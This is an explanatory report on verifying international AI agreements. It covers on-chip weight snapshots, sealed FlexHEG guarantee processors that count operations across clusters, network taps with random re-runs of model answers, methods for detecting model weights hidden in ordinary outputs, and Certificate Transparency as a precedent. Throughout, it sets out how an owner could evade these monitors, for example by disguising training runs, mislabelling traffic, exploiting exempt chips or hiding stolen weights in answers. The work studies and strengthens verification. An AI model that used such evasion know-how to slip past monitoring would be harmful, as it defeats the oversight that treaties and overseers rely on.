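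Nobody has shown any of this working on models of the size a treaty would cover. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling up proof-of-learning and making it resistant to cheating as unsolved problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging weights on chips as medium in feasibility, estimates that it would take one to five years to develop, and says it is probably worth attempting on existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still placed proof-of-training among the mechanisms that need research, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

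Re-running segments may be the most practical part, since it does not require new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes it, alongside recordings from outside the chip, as a way to test an owner's declarations about training or deployment. But the verifier needs hardware similar to the owner's. Choi and colleagues suggest that, where this is too expensive, the owner could repeat a segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to check.

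### Finding the weights

The firmware also has to know which part of the chip's memory to hash. Different training programs store the weights in different places, and the same memory holds training data and intermediate results. An owner who could mislead the firmware about the location would get a valid, signed hash of something other than the weights.

Shavit offers two solutions. The firmware could log the memory region that supposedly holds the weights together with a copy of the program running on the chip, so that inspectors could later work out where the program had stored the weights. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could examine and sign every program before the chip ran it, much as Apple approves software for its phones. This would be more reliable, but it would give the verifier a say over everything the owner ran.

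AI chips also do other scientific work, such as climate modelling, which has no model weights to record. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to tell such a job from training, so an owner could present a forbidden run as a simulation. He expected some chips would have to be exempt until somebody solved this, and he wanted exemptions for teaching and small-scale research too. With these exemptions, the system could guarantee only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the owner had allowed the verifier to monitor.

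Even a modest exemption could be large enough to hide a forbidden run. If 100,000 out of a million H100s kept no snapshots, those chips could in theory complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Shavit mentions restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they could not work together on a large model, but does not say how a verifier would later confirm what connections the owner had made. If a separate processor counted every chip's operations, a verifier would not have to find the weights, but the count alone could not show what the chip computed.

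## A recording processor sealed in with the chip

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to seal a second processor in a tamper-detecting case with each AI chip to record what the chip does. The computer scientist David "davidad" Dalrymple devised the concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report on it, dated April 2025. In the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say the aim is to let rival states verify each other's claims about AI without a trusted third party or revealing technical secrets.

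The added device, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and part of the chip's internal state. It encrypts what leaves and signs records of the chip's work. The chip's memory is also inside the enclosure, so an owner could not tap the memory connection from outside, as the TEE.fail researchers did with server processors. If sensors detect an intrusion, a circuit erases the secrets on both processors, including the signing key. This works like Johnston's anti-evidence seal, but on a computer instead of a container.

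### Where the recorder sits

In the second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) call a component on the chip's main data path an interlock. An interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, because the chip's data has to pass through the interlock whatever software the owner runs. The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more traffic it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne give rough estimates for Nvidia's H100.

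| Connection | Data per second | Share of the H100's computing power needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| NVLink, between neighbouring GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption hardware could do this work instead of the GPU. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it in the cheapest place, the network card that links a server to the rest of the data centre. Outside companies can replace this card without redesigning the GPU, and Amazon already fits its own in Nvidia's racks. But the 72 GPUs in one of those racks exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. A recorder on the card would capture only the data entering and leaving the group. It could also read the GPUs' memory over PCIe, but a skilled attacker might falsify those readings on the way.

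### Recording and enforcement

The simplest use of the guarantee processor is logging and auditing. It would take over the recording in Shavit's snapshot scheme, and could also log the programs the chip ran and its network traffic. The owner could keep these records on site and open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder. Alternatively, regulators could receive them after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable.

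Petrie and Aarne want the processor to hold months of logs. Most of the storage could be ordinary memory, with a small secure memory holding the log head to detect changes to the rest. Keeping old logs also deters cheating, because a verifier who develops a better test can apply it to past records. But manual audits would take skilled engineers a long time and expose the owner's methods.

Logging does not stop the chip from doing anything. The same hardware could enforce rules, for instance by blocking any operation that would take a training run over an agreed limit, but that would require a more demanding design.

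| | Recording only | Enforcing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training run | Goes ahead and leaves evidence | The processor blocks it |
| Enclosure | Has to show tampering afterwards | Has to disable the chip before an attacker can get round the rules |
| Software updates | Can be voluntary, since signed claims identify the rules they refer to | Have to be compulsory, for example through licences that expire |
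| Owner who wants to leave the agreement | Can stop providing evidence and accept the consequences | Has to defeat the hardware |

Recording can work with the weaker enclosure because the verifier only has to worry about an owner who wants to cheat without being caught. An owner who breaks an agreement openly has no reason to falsify the log.

### Counting operations across many chips

A limit on training applies to the whole run, but each chip does only a small share and sees what look like ordinary matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne work through a way to add up the operations, known as FLOPs, across a cluster:

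1. The owner switches each chip off and on again to clear any stored data.
2. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every chip that contributed to the work so far, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

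The separate counts prevent double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips had done only 3,000 between them. The table continues the example with 500 more operations on A and a third chip, C.

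| Step | Log after the step | Total | Running total without separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and does 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result and does 500 more | A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| C receives results from both and does 100 | A 2,500, B 1,000, C 100 | 3,600 | 8,600 |

At the last step, C receives two counts for A, 2,000 from B and 2,500 from A itself, and keeps the higher. The total therefore covers every operation that could have influenced the data C now holds. It can miss work whose results a chip never sent on, such as failed attempts at writing artificial training text.

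Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes, which is small beside the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. The log is sent before the result, and a chip might do more work while it is still sending the result. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds it. This overstates the count slightly, but the error does not build up, because receivers keep the highest value rather than adding the values.

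### Protecting the counts on the cables

The owner controls the cables between enclosures and could try to lower a count in transit. To prevent this, the guarantee processors set up encrypted channels before the work starts. The owner declares which devices will exchange data. Each processor obtains the public keys of the devices it will send to, generates a random session key, and sends that key to each recipient, encrypted so that only that recipient can read it. The session key protects all later traffic, including the counts, so a recipient can detect any change.

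A processor could get the public keys from a table stored on site, or ask an outside body for permission to connect. In the second case, that body would have a record of which chips the owner had linked, which a treaty limiting the number of linked chips would need.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. An attacker who breaks open one enclosure without triggering the erasure could use the keys inside to forge messages from every chip that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each processor occasionally use its private key, which the other devices do not have, to sign a hash of what it has sent.

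### Work disguised as data

An owner could also split a large run into several smaller ones and feed the result of each into the next as if it were ordinary training data. To help detect this, the interlock can log a hash of everything that enters the cluster from outside. An auditor would then inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking where it came from, and confirm that the hash belongs to human-made material.

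Alternatively, the rule could require proof that outside data is old. If the data's hash must have appeared on a public blockchain at least three months earlier, the owner cannot load a model that was half-trained last week. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an owner limited to 10²⁶ operations per run would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by repeatedly restarting from a half-trained model. The rule would also delay honest developers who want to train on recent data, unless an auditor approved the data.

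The calculation depends on each interlock measuring how much work its own chip has done, which Petrie and Aarne assume it can do. They suggest doing this with the chip's performance counters, the programs it runs or its power consumption. Ansari considers the existing counters weak against a hostile owner, but the enclosure would make them harder to reach.

If the local counts are right, the processors can combine them into a claim such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations" without revealing the exact figure. An owner who says no forbidden run took place could also present signed records of all chip time in the data centre, including idle time, to help show that nothing was omitted. If 1,000 chips were available for 30 days and the records cover only 24,000 chip-days, the owner still has to account for the other 6,000.

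### The declared compute graph

A count does not show what the chip was computing, so Petrie and Aarne propose that the owner's software declare each operation to the guarantee processor. Together the declarations form a compute graph, a record of every calculation and data transfer and of how each result feeds into the next. The software could declare the whole graph in advance, but Petrie and Aarne prefer declarations made during the work, because in some models the part of the network used is determined only as the model runs.

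The guarantee processor checks declarations in two ways. For data transfers, it compares them with the authenticated traffic between enclosures. For calculations, it reads the inputs from the chip's memory, repeats a random sample of the work and compares the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor with about 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. If it repeats a random 1/192 of the work, an owner who falsifies one piece will probably not be caught, but after 600 false pieces the chance of being caught is about 96 percent. This assumes that the processor reads the chip's real memory.

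The graph could fill a gap in Shavit's scheme, which had no simple way to distinguish a climate simulation from a training run. Training by gradient descent involves a recognisable sequence of operations, which software could look for in the graph. The software might also look for reinforcement learning, or check that the developer ran required safety tests. Nobody has yet built software that does this reliably when the owner disguises the work.

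The records would also be very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip performs ten operations a second and that each operation takes a kilobyte to describe. For 100,000 chips, that makes a gigabyte a second, or about 2,600 terabytes a month. The processors would have to store the graph in pieces and summarise it as they went along, perhaps each time the developer saved a copy of the model.

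### When the enclosure or the log fails

The log is credible only while the enclosure keeps the signing key secret, and an inspector hundreds of kilometres away needs the log to tell whether the enclosure is intact. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send signed "all OK" messages, like the radio reports from nuclear seals, so that a verifier can investigate any device that stops sending them.

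| What goes wrong | What still protects the verifier | What the verifier notices |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody opens the enclosure and the sensors respond | The key is gone, so nobody can sign new records; the old signatures still verify | The "all OK" messages stop |
| Somebody opens the enclosure and the sensors miss it | Only log heads already held by outsiders, and any marks an inspector can find | Nothing at a distance, because the thief can sign "all OK" |
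| A software flaw lets the owner falsify records | The enclosure still protects the key, but the processor signs false entries | Nothing, even on inspection of the enclosure |
| The power goes off | A battery keeps the sensors working | A gap in the log, which the owner has to explain |

Switching a chip off would be a natural first step in attacking it. In the report's third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose logging every time a device goes on or off and asking the owner about the gaps at the next inspection.

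A design without a battery could derive its key from the enclosure. A fine conducting mesh in the wall has slightly different electrical properties in every unit, and the device can compute the key from them each time it starts. Cutting the mesh changes these properties, so the device can no longer compute the key. But computing the key may take seconds, too slow to respond to some attacks, and an attacker might read it from the circuits while the device is using it.

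Other designs measure the enclosure continuously. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) examines sensors that fill a case with radio waves and monitor the pattern for changes. An earlier version rested on the assumption that attackers could not predict how their tools would affect the signal. According to the 2025 paper, a determined attacker might learn to predict these effects by building or simulating a copy of the case. An owner with thousands of identical servers could experiment on those.

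### Heat, repairs and cost

Existing secure enclosures mostly protect small cryptographic processors, whereas an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts. Cooling air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving an opening for a probe. AI hardware also breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. Operators need to replace faulty parts, but an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it. Putting spare GPUs inside a larger enclosure would reduce repairs, but one successful break-in would expose more GPUs.

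Petrie and Aarne think the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that a state could probably do it. They don't know how much each device would cost to attack, which determines whether an owner could attack thousands of them.

They divide the remaining work into four projects.

| Project | Estimated effort |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure from existing technology | 2 to 10 person-years |
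| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to study existing parts, 10 to 40 to design a new one |
| Accurate compute graph | About 24 person-years |
| Software to check the graph against rules | 4 person-years for simple rules, 10 or more for harder ones |

These add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, and Petrie and Aarne put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. They expect deployment within two to four years if the parts fit existing servers easily. If manufacturers have to build the recorder into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that those chips will take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. They had hoped to have the system ready by 2027, before most of the planned data centres were built.

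Prototypes cover only parts of the design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a demonstration unit, made from off-the-shelf parts and costing less than $5,000, that was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas covered tests of using commercially available products to destroy a GPU when somebody tampers with it. In a hiring post, jonathan h writes that the company TamperSec makes enclosures that prevent changes to AI chips at the scale of nanometres, but this is the company's claim about its own product.

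In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development. He considered FlexHEG easier to protect physically than designs that spread security circuits across the chip, but warned that its one processor is a single point of failure. He also noted that nobody had published how much performance is lost by passing all of a chip's data through it. Petrie and Aarne's encryption figures fill only part of this gap, because they estimate computing power and not the delay to a training run.

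### Why a rival state might refuse it

A state subject to verification may also help design the equipment, and could deliberately weaken it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can breach. Publishing the design would help with software and circuits, which outsiders can analyse. But they think physical defences are harder to check and may need to be designed jointly, with engineers from each side justifying every choice.

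States that cannot work together could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. Every output would have to match, so the two sides would have to collude to produce a false record. This extends Simmons's idea for treaty seismographs from signatures to the whole recorder. The two processors would need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps one nested inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the device if the outputs differ, but this would let either side stop the other's chips by making its own processor output something different. A system that only keeps records could log the mismatch and keep running.

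A factory could also add a flaw after everyone has approved the design. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers from each bloc, independent testing, and random allocation of finished devices so that no buyer can obtain a whole compromised batch. Inspectors would also examine one device in every thousand in detail. The chance of picking at least one bad device would be about 10 percent if there were 100 of them, 63 percent if there were 1,000, and about 95 percent if there were 3,000. Sampling therefore protects better against a hidden training run, which needs thousands of chips, than against the theft of a model, which may need only one bad device.

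The remaining objection is that governments could misuse a control built into every AI chip. Fleet Intelligence raised the same worry among Nvidia's foreign customers. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) presents the concept as security requirements that give nobody a covert channel for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If the system is used for enforcement, they would require several states to sign each change of rules. Aarne and Petrie argue that a system used only for verification gives governments no new power to restrict anyone, because the owner always knows what is being claimed and can refuse to provide the claim. But a government could punish the refusal, and the protection ends if someone installs an update that adds enforcement. Petrie and colleagues think early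 versions probably could not rule out such updates in advance.

The proposal has also become less private as its designers have worked on it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) claimed that checking rules on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that nobody could justify that much trust in hardware without years of use. They now expect occasional in-person inspections, which require a list of each device's owner and location.

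## Recording from the network cables outside the chip

A verifier could also distrust every chip in the owner's servers and record the data that pass through the cables around them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes such a system for a treaty between rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and published the paper as a working draft so that others could point out its mistakes. Readers of the forum LessWrong, where it appeared, have raised several.

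Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its transistors, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for treaty inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, the two sides both need to trust only simple optical and other analogue parts, and each does its calculations on its own computers. The equipment should be fitted to existing data centres within weeks or months, and ideally add less than 1 percent to the cost of the hardware it monitors.

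### Copying the traffic

The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that part of the light in one passes into the other. Both sides can check it under a microscope because it contains no electronics. Network taps, which copy traffic, are already common. Deutsche Börse uses 60 of them to copy, time-stamp and store the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange.

In the treaty version, the copied signal goes to a device with fixed circuits and no software. The device hashes the traffic in slices and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner gets a copy of everything the device sends and computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the device sent anything else.

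A tap could still be rigged to leak information through the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the owner's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, then forwards it in batches or at random intervals. The owner could use that equipment to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns the forwarded signal to the tap, which compares it with what it sent. The tap adds no time-stamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Both sides instead record when each hash arrives, which ties the traffic it covers to that time.

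A tap can surround a group of a few hundred chips that answer users' questions. The heavy traffic between those chips stays inside the group, and only requests, answers, files and management commands cross the tap. Training needs either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it, and those inner taps would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price.

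### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a language model to summarise a contract. The numbers here are invented.

1. The request comes in over the tapped cable and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands.
2. The tap hashes this stream without knowing where one item ends and the next begins. The summary falls in slice 5,017. The verifier and the owner both store the hash.
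3. The owner stores the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each range of slices contains.
4. Three months later, the verifier picks slices 5,010 to 5,020 at random. It sends this challenge over a one-way link to a closed set of computers at the owner's site.
5. The owner loads the stored traffic for those slices, the manifest entries, and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
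6. Three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the owner, the verifier and a third party, hash the traffic and compare the results with the hashes from three months earlier. They then reassemble the request and the answer and run the model again.
7. Each set decides whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer shows a forbidden use. If all three agree, they release the verdict. When nothing is wrong, it can consist of just the challenged hashes.

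The model has to run on a powerful AI chip, which the verifier may not trust. A small, simple computer therefore sends the chip the request but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy it. The small computer then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

Until a challenge, the verifier holds only a series of hashes. It cannot read the traffic from them, and because the tap cuts the stream without regard to its contents, the verifier cannot tell whether a slice held an answer, part of a file or a technician's commands. Someone could use a hash to confirm a guess at a slice's contents, but only if the guess matched every byte. The verifier would still get a rough idea of how much data passed.

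The manifest helps the verifier choose what to challenge, for example only answers from a particular model. The owner could lie in it, but the closed computers would compare the label of any challenged slice with the traffic, and a false label would fail. However, if the verifier challenges only slices labelled "answers", the owner can hide forbidden work by labelling it "file download", so some challenges have to ignore the manifest. One LessWrong commenter worried that an owner with influence over the labels, the slicing and the sampling rules could exploit them.

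### What random checks can find

If a share p of the requests is forbidden, n random checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as when a verifier re-runs random segments of a training run. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the largest forbidden share that could plausibly have gone undetected. The first two columns of the table come from Cankaya's draft. The third applies these shares to the draft's example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day.

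| Checks, all clean | Forbidden share ruled out with 95% confidence | Requests a day that share represents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 500 million |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 51 million |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 5 million |

The number of checks does not grow with the size of the fleet, so finding large violations takes little work. The method is much less likely to catch a few thousand requests for help with a weapon. If an owner slipped in 5,000 such requests a day, 10,000 daily checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of catching one on a given day and about a 66 percent chance over a year. These figures also assume that checking a violating request always reveals the violation.

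Cankaya argues that such odds can still deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, because it may lose the whole agreement if it is caught once. The verifier can also retest old slices with better software, as with FlexHEG's stored logs.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, might eventually replace the closed computers. One GPU took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, so 100 GPUs could make about 11,000 proofs a day. But the proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown how to efficiently reproduce an AI chip's rounding errors inside them.

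### When the re-run gives a different answer

Recomputing the contract summary may produce slightly different words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. With the same seed it should pick the same token, but AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

Cankaya proposes that the owner record everything that affects the order of the arithmetic, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided up the model, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last of these changes while the model is running. A computer of a different type could then repeat the arithmetic exactly, which Cankaya reports having done with a small model, Qwen3 4B. One commenter objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would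 prevent exact repetition. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results, and the commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya would start with inference and audit finished models until methods for training are ready.

Another approach accepts small differences and measures whether rounding could explain them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for catching a hacker who controls a company's servers and hides stolen weights in ordinary answers. An owner could send out the results of a hidden training run the same way.

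The verifier re-runs the model with the original seed. Suppose the re-run gives "agreement" a score of 7.31 and "contract" 7.30, and the recorded answer contains "contract". Rounding could easily have reversed the two, so this is weak evidence of tampering. A recorded word with a score of 2.1 would be strong evidence. The verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating it token by token.

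Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, their method limited hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model through a channel that normally carries about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in their abstract but as 0.01 percent in their list of contributions. Over a million checks, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false alarms, and the second about 100.

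A related method, DiFR, detects when a provider has secretly substituted a compressed version of a model. With 300 tokens of output, it separated honest runs from compressed ones with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A variant that also compares the model's internal values needed only two tokens.

Repeated checks create another difficulty, because a test with even a small false-alarm rate will eventually flag an honest owner. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that the verifier can check after every answer while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. On four models, the test quickly caught attackers who chose tokens without using the seed, but within 250 answers it missed some who used the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, 250 answers of 400 tokens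 carry 3,000 bits, which is enough for a cryptographic key but far too little for a model's weights.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same reasoning to treaties. The verifier checks how well a permitted calculation predicts each token. The information that the calculation fails to predict is an upper limit on how much the owner could have used to send out forbidden results.

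### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, treats taps as one of six largely independent kinds of evidence, which it calls layers. Workload certificates, in which a chip signs a statement of the code and data that produced a result, belong to the on-chip layer. The paper groups the sealed recording processor of the FlexHEG proposal with the taps.

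| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed workload certificates | Limited version exists; severe security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of traffic, compared with declared work | May fit existing chips; technical and security problems remain |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, plus re-runs of declared work | May fit existing chips; unsolved technical problems |
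| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from staff | Precedents exist; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Precedents exist; hard for others to confirm |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years, with serious effort. Cankaya's draft is also at an early stage, and its design includes a filter to remove hidden signals from network traffic that nobody has yet built in fixed circuits.

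### Work that never crosses the cable

Taps record communication, so a calculation that stays inside the monitored group does not appear in their hashes. An owner could train a forbidden model there between customers' requests, using data it had declared as ordinary uploads. The taps would help detect this when the owner tried to get the model out, because the closed computers could not reproduce that traffic from any permitted work.

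To find the hidden work itself, the verifier has to account for the chips' time. If the declared requests would have kept the chips busy for 14 hours a day but power readings show 23 hours of heavy use, the owner has to explain the other 9 hours. The verifier can also erase whatever the owner left in a machine's memory by filling it with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of that data. If the machine can return them all promptly, it has no room for a hidden model, provided it cannot fetch the answers from another computer. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

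A technician could also carry a one-terabyte model out on a disk that fits in a pocket. Radio waves and power lines offer slower routes. Cankaya thinks defenders could limit these to less than a few kilobits a second but not block them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending that model would take about 250 years, but sending the answer to a single question could take seconds.

Traffic between customers and a data centre is normally encrypted, which complicates the taps. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, leaves encrypted traffic aside but expects that the design can be adapted, for instance by having the owner deposit its keys with someone. The design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* records hashes of the encrypted traffic.

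None of this helps if the owner has a data centre the verifier does not know about. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the scheme needs a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed, but called this a separate and more political problem. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, supported by satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They also note that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Better taps on declared sites therefore make a secret site more attractive.

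### Cheating or a fault

A failed check does not show who or what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem.

| What happens during the check | If the owner or verifier is cheating | If there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stored traffic is missing or does not match its hash | The owner destroyed or changed it | A disk failed |
| The re-run gives a different answer | The owner declared the wrong model or settings | The owner recorded the settings badly, or a chip made an error |
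| The three sets of computers disagree | One party has rigged its computers | One set has a bug |

Cankaya treats missing or mismatched traffic as an outright failure by the owner, which is strict but reasonable, since the owner can keep spare copies. The other two cases need an investigation. Repeating the re-run would remove a temporary error in the checking computers, but not an error that the owner's chip made months earlier, because the tap has already hashed the wrong answer.

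Innocent failures make cheating harder to spot, as with the missed radio reports from nuclear seals. If the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and one in a thousand fails innocently, it would see about ten innocent failures a day and hardly notice an eleventh caused by cheating. Treating all eleven as treaty violations would soon destroy the agreement. A LessWrong commenter argued that this undermines the draft's theory of deterrence, because one detection is enough only if it means someone cheated. The problem is worse when AI software has to judge whether an answer amounts to forbidden use, because this will produce more false alarms than comparing hashes.

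Cankaya proposes measuring, before the treaty starts, how often honest systems fail. The two sides would also agree on steps that reveal more information until they can settle the cause of a failure. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, from requests for clarification to closer investigation, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Neither Cankaya nor Baker and colleagues say how many unexplained failures should trigger each step. The parties would also need to limit the number of disagreements between the computers, because a verifier could make its own computers fail on purpose and use each failure to send one bit of secret information.

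### Guarding the cables

One unrecorded cable, or one person with a disk, could defeat the system without breaking its cryptography. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the tap cables, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Sensors would check the servers for suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, seals and sensors, and confirm who had made each tap.

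*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* also proposes enclosures, jamming and unannounced inspections. The parts would cost an estimated 1 percent or less of the cost of the monitored cluster, not including guards' wages.

Cankaya includes tamper-evident seals in this design but does not expect them to stop a state on their own. An owner could build a replica of the whole installation and practise an attack until it worked reliably. At the real site, the owner would then have to get past the taps, cameras, guards and inspectors in a single attempt. Guards can be bribed or threatened, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who also watch each other.

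## Certificate Transparency: a public log of web certificates

Certificate Transparency protects its records by publishing them, rather than by guarding the building they come from, as Cankaya's design does. Since 2013 its logs have recorded web certificates, the signed statements that browsers use to tell a real website from a fake one. Anyone can download and check the logs, so website owners do not have to trust the log operators about what the logs contain.

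### Any authority, any website

A web certificate states that a public key belongs to a particular domain, such as example.com. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these certificates, and each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* explains that an authority can issue a certificate for almost any domain unless it is under a technical restriction. A bank that chooses its own authority carefully is therefore still exposed to any careless authority on the list. An attacker who has a false certificate for the bank's domain and can redirect a customer's traffic can pose as the bank while the customer's browser reports a secure connection.

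In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and signed false certificates for services including Google, Skype and Yahoo. According to ITLDC, Mozilla first counted over 200 and investigators later found 531, but DigiNotar's logs were too poor to establish the exact total. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*, writes that attackers allegedly used the certificates to intercept Iranian users' traffic, and that DigiNotar did not survive. Attackers also obtained nine false certificates through another authority, Comodo. Domain owners had no reliable way to find out about false certificates, because often only the attackers and their victims saw them.

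Three Google engineers began working on a remedy the same year. In *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), they proposed that authorities enter all their certificates in public logs, and that browsers eventually refuse any certificate not in one. The logs would not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the domain's owner would be able to find it.

### From request to browser

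Five kinds of participant share the work, and one organisation can take several of the roles.

| Role | Typical examples | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | DigiCert, Let's Encrypt | Sends each certificate to the logs before issuing it |
| Log | A service run by an authority or a browser maker | Adds certificates to a public list and signs the list's head |
| Browser | Chrome, Safari, Firefox | Refuses certificates that approved logs have not accepted |
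| Monitor | A domain owner, or a company that owners hire | Reads every new entry and looks for unexpected certificates |
| Auditor | A browser maker, or a monitor | Checks that the logs keep their promises and never rewrite the past |

When a website owner asks for a certificate, the process runs as follows:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain.
2. It signs a precertificate, a draft with a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends this to several logs.
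3. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to an authority it recognises, and at once returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority copies the promises into the final certificate and gives it to the website owner.
5. The visitor's browser checks the signature on each promise, using its own list of approved logs and their public keys.

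The precertificate is needed because the promises must go inside a certificate that does not exist yet. Laurie and colleagues' rules treat signing a false precertificate as seriously as issuing a false certificate. A log must also store every signature that links a certificate to a recognised authority, so that the authority cannot avoid blame by submitting only part of the chain.

The browser normally checks only the promises, not the log. A false certificate can therefore work for up to 24 hours before anyone can find it, and a dishonest log operator could sign a promise and never keep it. Auditors detect a broken promise by asking the log to prove that the certificate is there. The request can reveal to the log operator which website somebody has visited, so Laurie and colleagues suggest asking about a batch of certificates, or asking a trusted auditor instead.

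### Proofs from a tree of hashes

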